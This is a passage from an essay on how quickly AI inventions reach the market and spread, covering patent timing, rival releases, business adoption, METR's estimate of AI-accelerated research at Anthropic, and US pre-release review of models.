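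A larger sample would help, but an automated attempt to build one shows how easily the measurement fails. Bin Ramli (2026), in *Hyperspherical Semantic Trajectory Analysis*, sorted 20,000 research papers and 10,000 US patents from the past decade into eight topics. For each topic, the method finds the time shift that best aligns quarterly patent counts with quarterly paper counts. It placed patents ahead of papers in all eight topics, by 2.5 to 8 years, and by 4.5 years for large language models, although patents should follow papers by some years.

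In this sample, patents on language models wrongly appear to precede the research by years. The patents stop in 2025, and Bin Ramli notes that applications take 18 to 36 months to appear in public databases, so many recent ones must be missing. Updates to the index also inflate the count of papers in 2026. As a result, the peak for patents falls too early and the peak for papers too late. At the largest shift, the two series overlap by fewer than three years. Bin Ramli describes the result as a feature of this particular sample, and we cannot infer anything about the lag in AI from it.

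### How soon rivals followed

The evidence for fast imitation is stronger. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a preview of its reasoning model 69 days after o1-preview. The interval is 130 days if measured to R1, the finished model with paid access, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. Anthropic opened access to its chatbot Claude 104 days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. In image generation, Midjourney opened its service to the public eight days before DALL·E 2 went on sale.

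All of these are shorter than the roughly ten months that Agarwal and Gort's trend implies for 2026 and the 171 days that Poletti and colleagues found for new products in 2004. These are only a few conspicuous cases, but it would take many slow ones to bring the average back to 3.4 years.

This is probably partly because the rivals were already at work. Anthropic had been developing language models before ChatGPT existed, and DeepSeek cannot have started from nothing in September 2024. Published research gave everybody much the same ideas, and most of them could buy the same chips and cloud services. OpenAI made o1 harder to copy by hiding most of its reasoning from users, but this gained OpenAI a few months at most. DeepSeek then published its method and model, which made the task easier for later entrants.

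### Missing methods and slow users

Suppose that the innovation lag in AI really is close to zero. The time until some new ability is in wide use is still a sum of three parts:

years until wide use = years until the invention + innovation lag + years of diffusion

If an ability needs a method that will take eight years to invent, two to bring to market and ten to spread, the total is 20 years. Removing the two-year lag to market would leave 18. A forecaster who knows that finished methods reach customers within weeks still doesn't know how long invention or spread will take.

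The lag from invention to commercial introduction begins only once a method works, so nobody could have used the lags of earlier products to predict when reasoning models would be released. In January 2024, Ben-Ishai and colleagues listed planning and memory among the gaps that limited the use of language models. OpenAI released o1-preview eight months later. The earlier lags would have been just as short if the necessary training methods had taken until 2030.

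Data on businesses give some idea of the third part. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, cites a Census Bureau survey showing that 25.0 per cent of US establishments now use AI. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60 per cent. Most establishments with more than 250 employees expect to be using AI in six months, while growth in its use has slowed at those with fewer than ten.

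Cox and Alm's chart also uses a threshold of one quarter, which the internet reached in seven years and the personal computer in 16. Business use of AI reached it about four years after ChatGPT's release. The comparison overstates AI's relative speed, because Cox and Alm counted households, while the survey counts an establishment as using AI if it does so in any business function. The Census Bureau adopted that broad wording only in November 2025, so earlier results are not directly comparable.

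Firms expect the share using AI to be 28.2 per cent in six months. If it kept rising at that rate, half of all establishments would use AI by late 2030. But adoption is now 2.3 percentage points above what firms predicted six months ago. If their current forecast is too low by the same amount, the share would reach half by early 2029. A straight-line projection is crude here, as it was for the lags, and the slowdown among the smallest firms is a reason to favour the later date.

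The number of users can also grow slowly while use grows very fast. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8 times a year in 2026. The share of businesses using AI has not grown nearly as fast, so existing customers must be spending far more. The low figure for working hours in 2024 is therefore a poor guide to current use.

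Heavy use of AI may not change a workplace in the way people expect, either. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the backpropagation paper, advised people to stop training as radiologists. The Mayo Clinic now works with more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, yet according to Prospect it employs 55 per cent more radiologists than it did in 2016. Some effects on individuals came quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the popularity of AI companions surprised most observers.

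### Research that speeds itself up

Faster research would mainly shorten the first part of the sum, the wait for missing methods. The best evidence that this has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access to internal data and staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

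The detailed figures are less certain than the headline. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's internal index of benchmarks grew at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, but called that judgement substantially uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders cannot check it.

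Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimated how much faster researchers must be working for overall progress to double in speed. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods. If each supplied half of the earlier progress and computing power keeps growing as before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the rate of improvement with the same computing power takes 3², or nine, times the labour. Cotra settled on about ten because discoveries get harder once the easiest have been made. Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times.

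This result is very sensitive to the starting figure. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3 times or of 3 times. On the same assumptions, and before allowing for harder discoveries, an acceleration of 1.3 times implies 2.6 times the labour, while 3 times implies 25 times the labour.

The staff's own estimates also deserve some suspicion. In a trial in early 2025, METR found that experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. In a February update, METR (2026) thought that programmers had probably become faster since then, but called its new data very weak evidence of how much. Some participants were paid less than before, and those who ran several AI agents at once could not report their time reliably.

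Code output gives a firmer lower bound. In a July note, METR (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–24. If researchers had spent half their time on code, and code and other work matter equally, the gain is the square root of eight, or 2.8 times. Every model METR tried put the gain above 2 times. These estimates assume that a line of code is worth as much as before, which is doubtful when a machine can write lines so easily.

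Even a confirmed doubling would leave the forecast open. Take the method that needed eight years at the old pace:

| Pace of research | Years until the invention |
|---|---|
| 1.3 times the old pace | 6.2 |
| 2 times | 4 |
| 3 times | 2.7 |
| 2 times in the first year, then doubling every year | 2.25 |

The last row is a simple version of the compounding Cotra describes. Mowshowitz stresses that METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent it, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. We can't tell from one year of faster progress whether it is a single step up or the start of a compounding curve, just as we couldn't tell from Lynn's three averages whether the trend was linear or exponential.

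AI might also shorten the other two parts. Engineers who use AI to write software several times faster should be able to turn a finished model into products sooner, and customers can use the same tools to fit those products into their own systems. This will help least where the delay comes from clinical trials, construction or the need to win people's trust.

### Reviews before release and models held back

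Other developments could lengthen the lag. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to let the US government assess their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). The review is voluntary, and the order gives the government no power to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

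On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to halt foreign use of two models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on 1 July, 19 days after the order. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) treats the order as a sign that the United States lacks a settled way to regulate AI. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in October, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. The government finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October it was still unclear which models the framework covers (Conner, 2026).

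A 30-day delay would hardly change a lag of two or three years, but it would greatly lengthen the shortest intervals in the tables. The two weeks between the GPT-3 paper and OpenAI's API would more than triple. The delay could also distort the figures on competition. If OpenAI had waited 30 days to release o1-preview while DeepSeek, outside American jurisdiction, kept to its own timetable, the competitor-entry interval would have fallen from 69 days to 39. Uncertainty about the rules could delay a release longer than the review itself, since a company that doesn't know whether a model is covered may hold it back.

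Laboratories also choose to delay releases. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent much of the next seven months or so on safety testing before releasing it in March 2023. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that AI companies have internal models more powerful than any they sell. Adding recent internal models to the data raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9. With the public models alone, the data could be read as a single jump followed by progress at the old rate.

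Delaying a model's public release lengthens the lag only if the lag is measured to the first sale. A company that uses a new model to write its software and run its experiments is already using it commercially. If the lag ends with that internal use, it may end within days of the model being ready, and a review before public release would not lengthen it.
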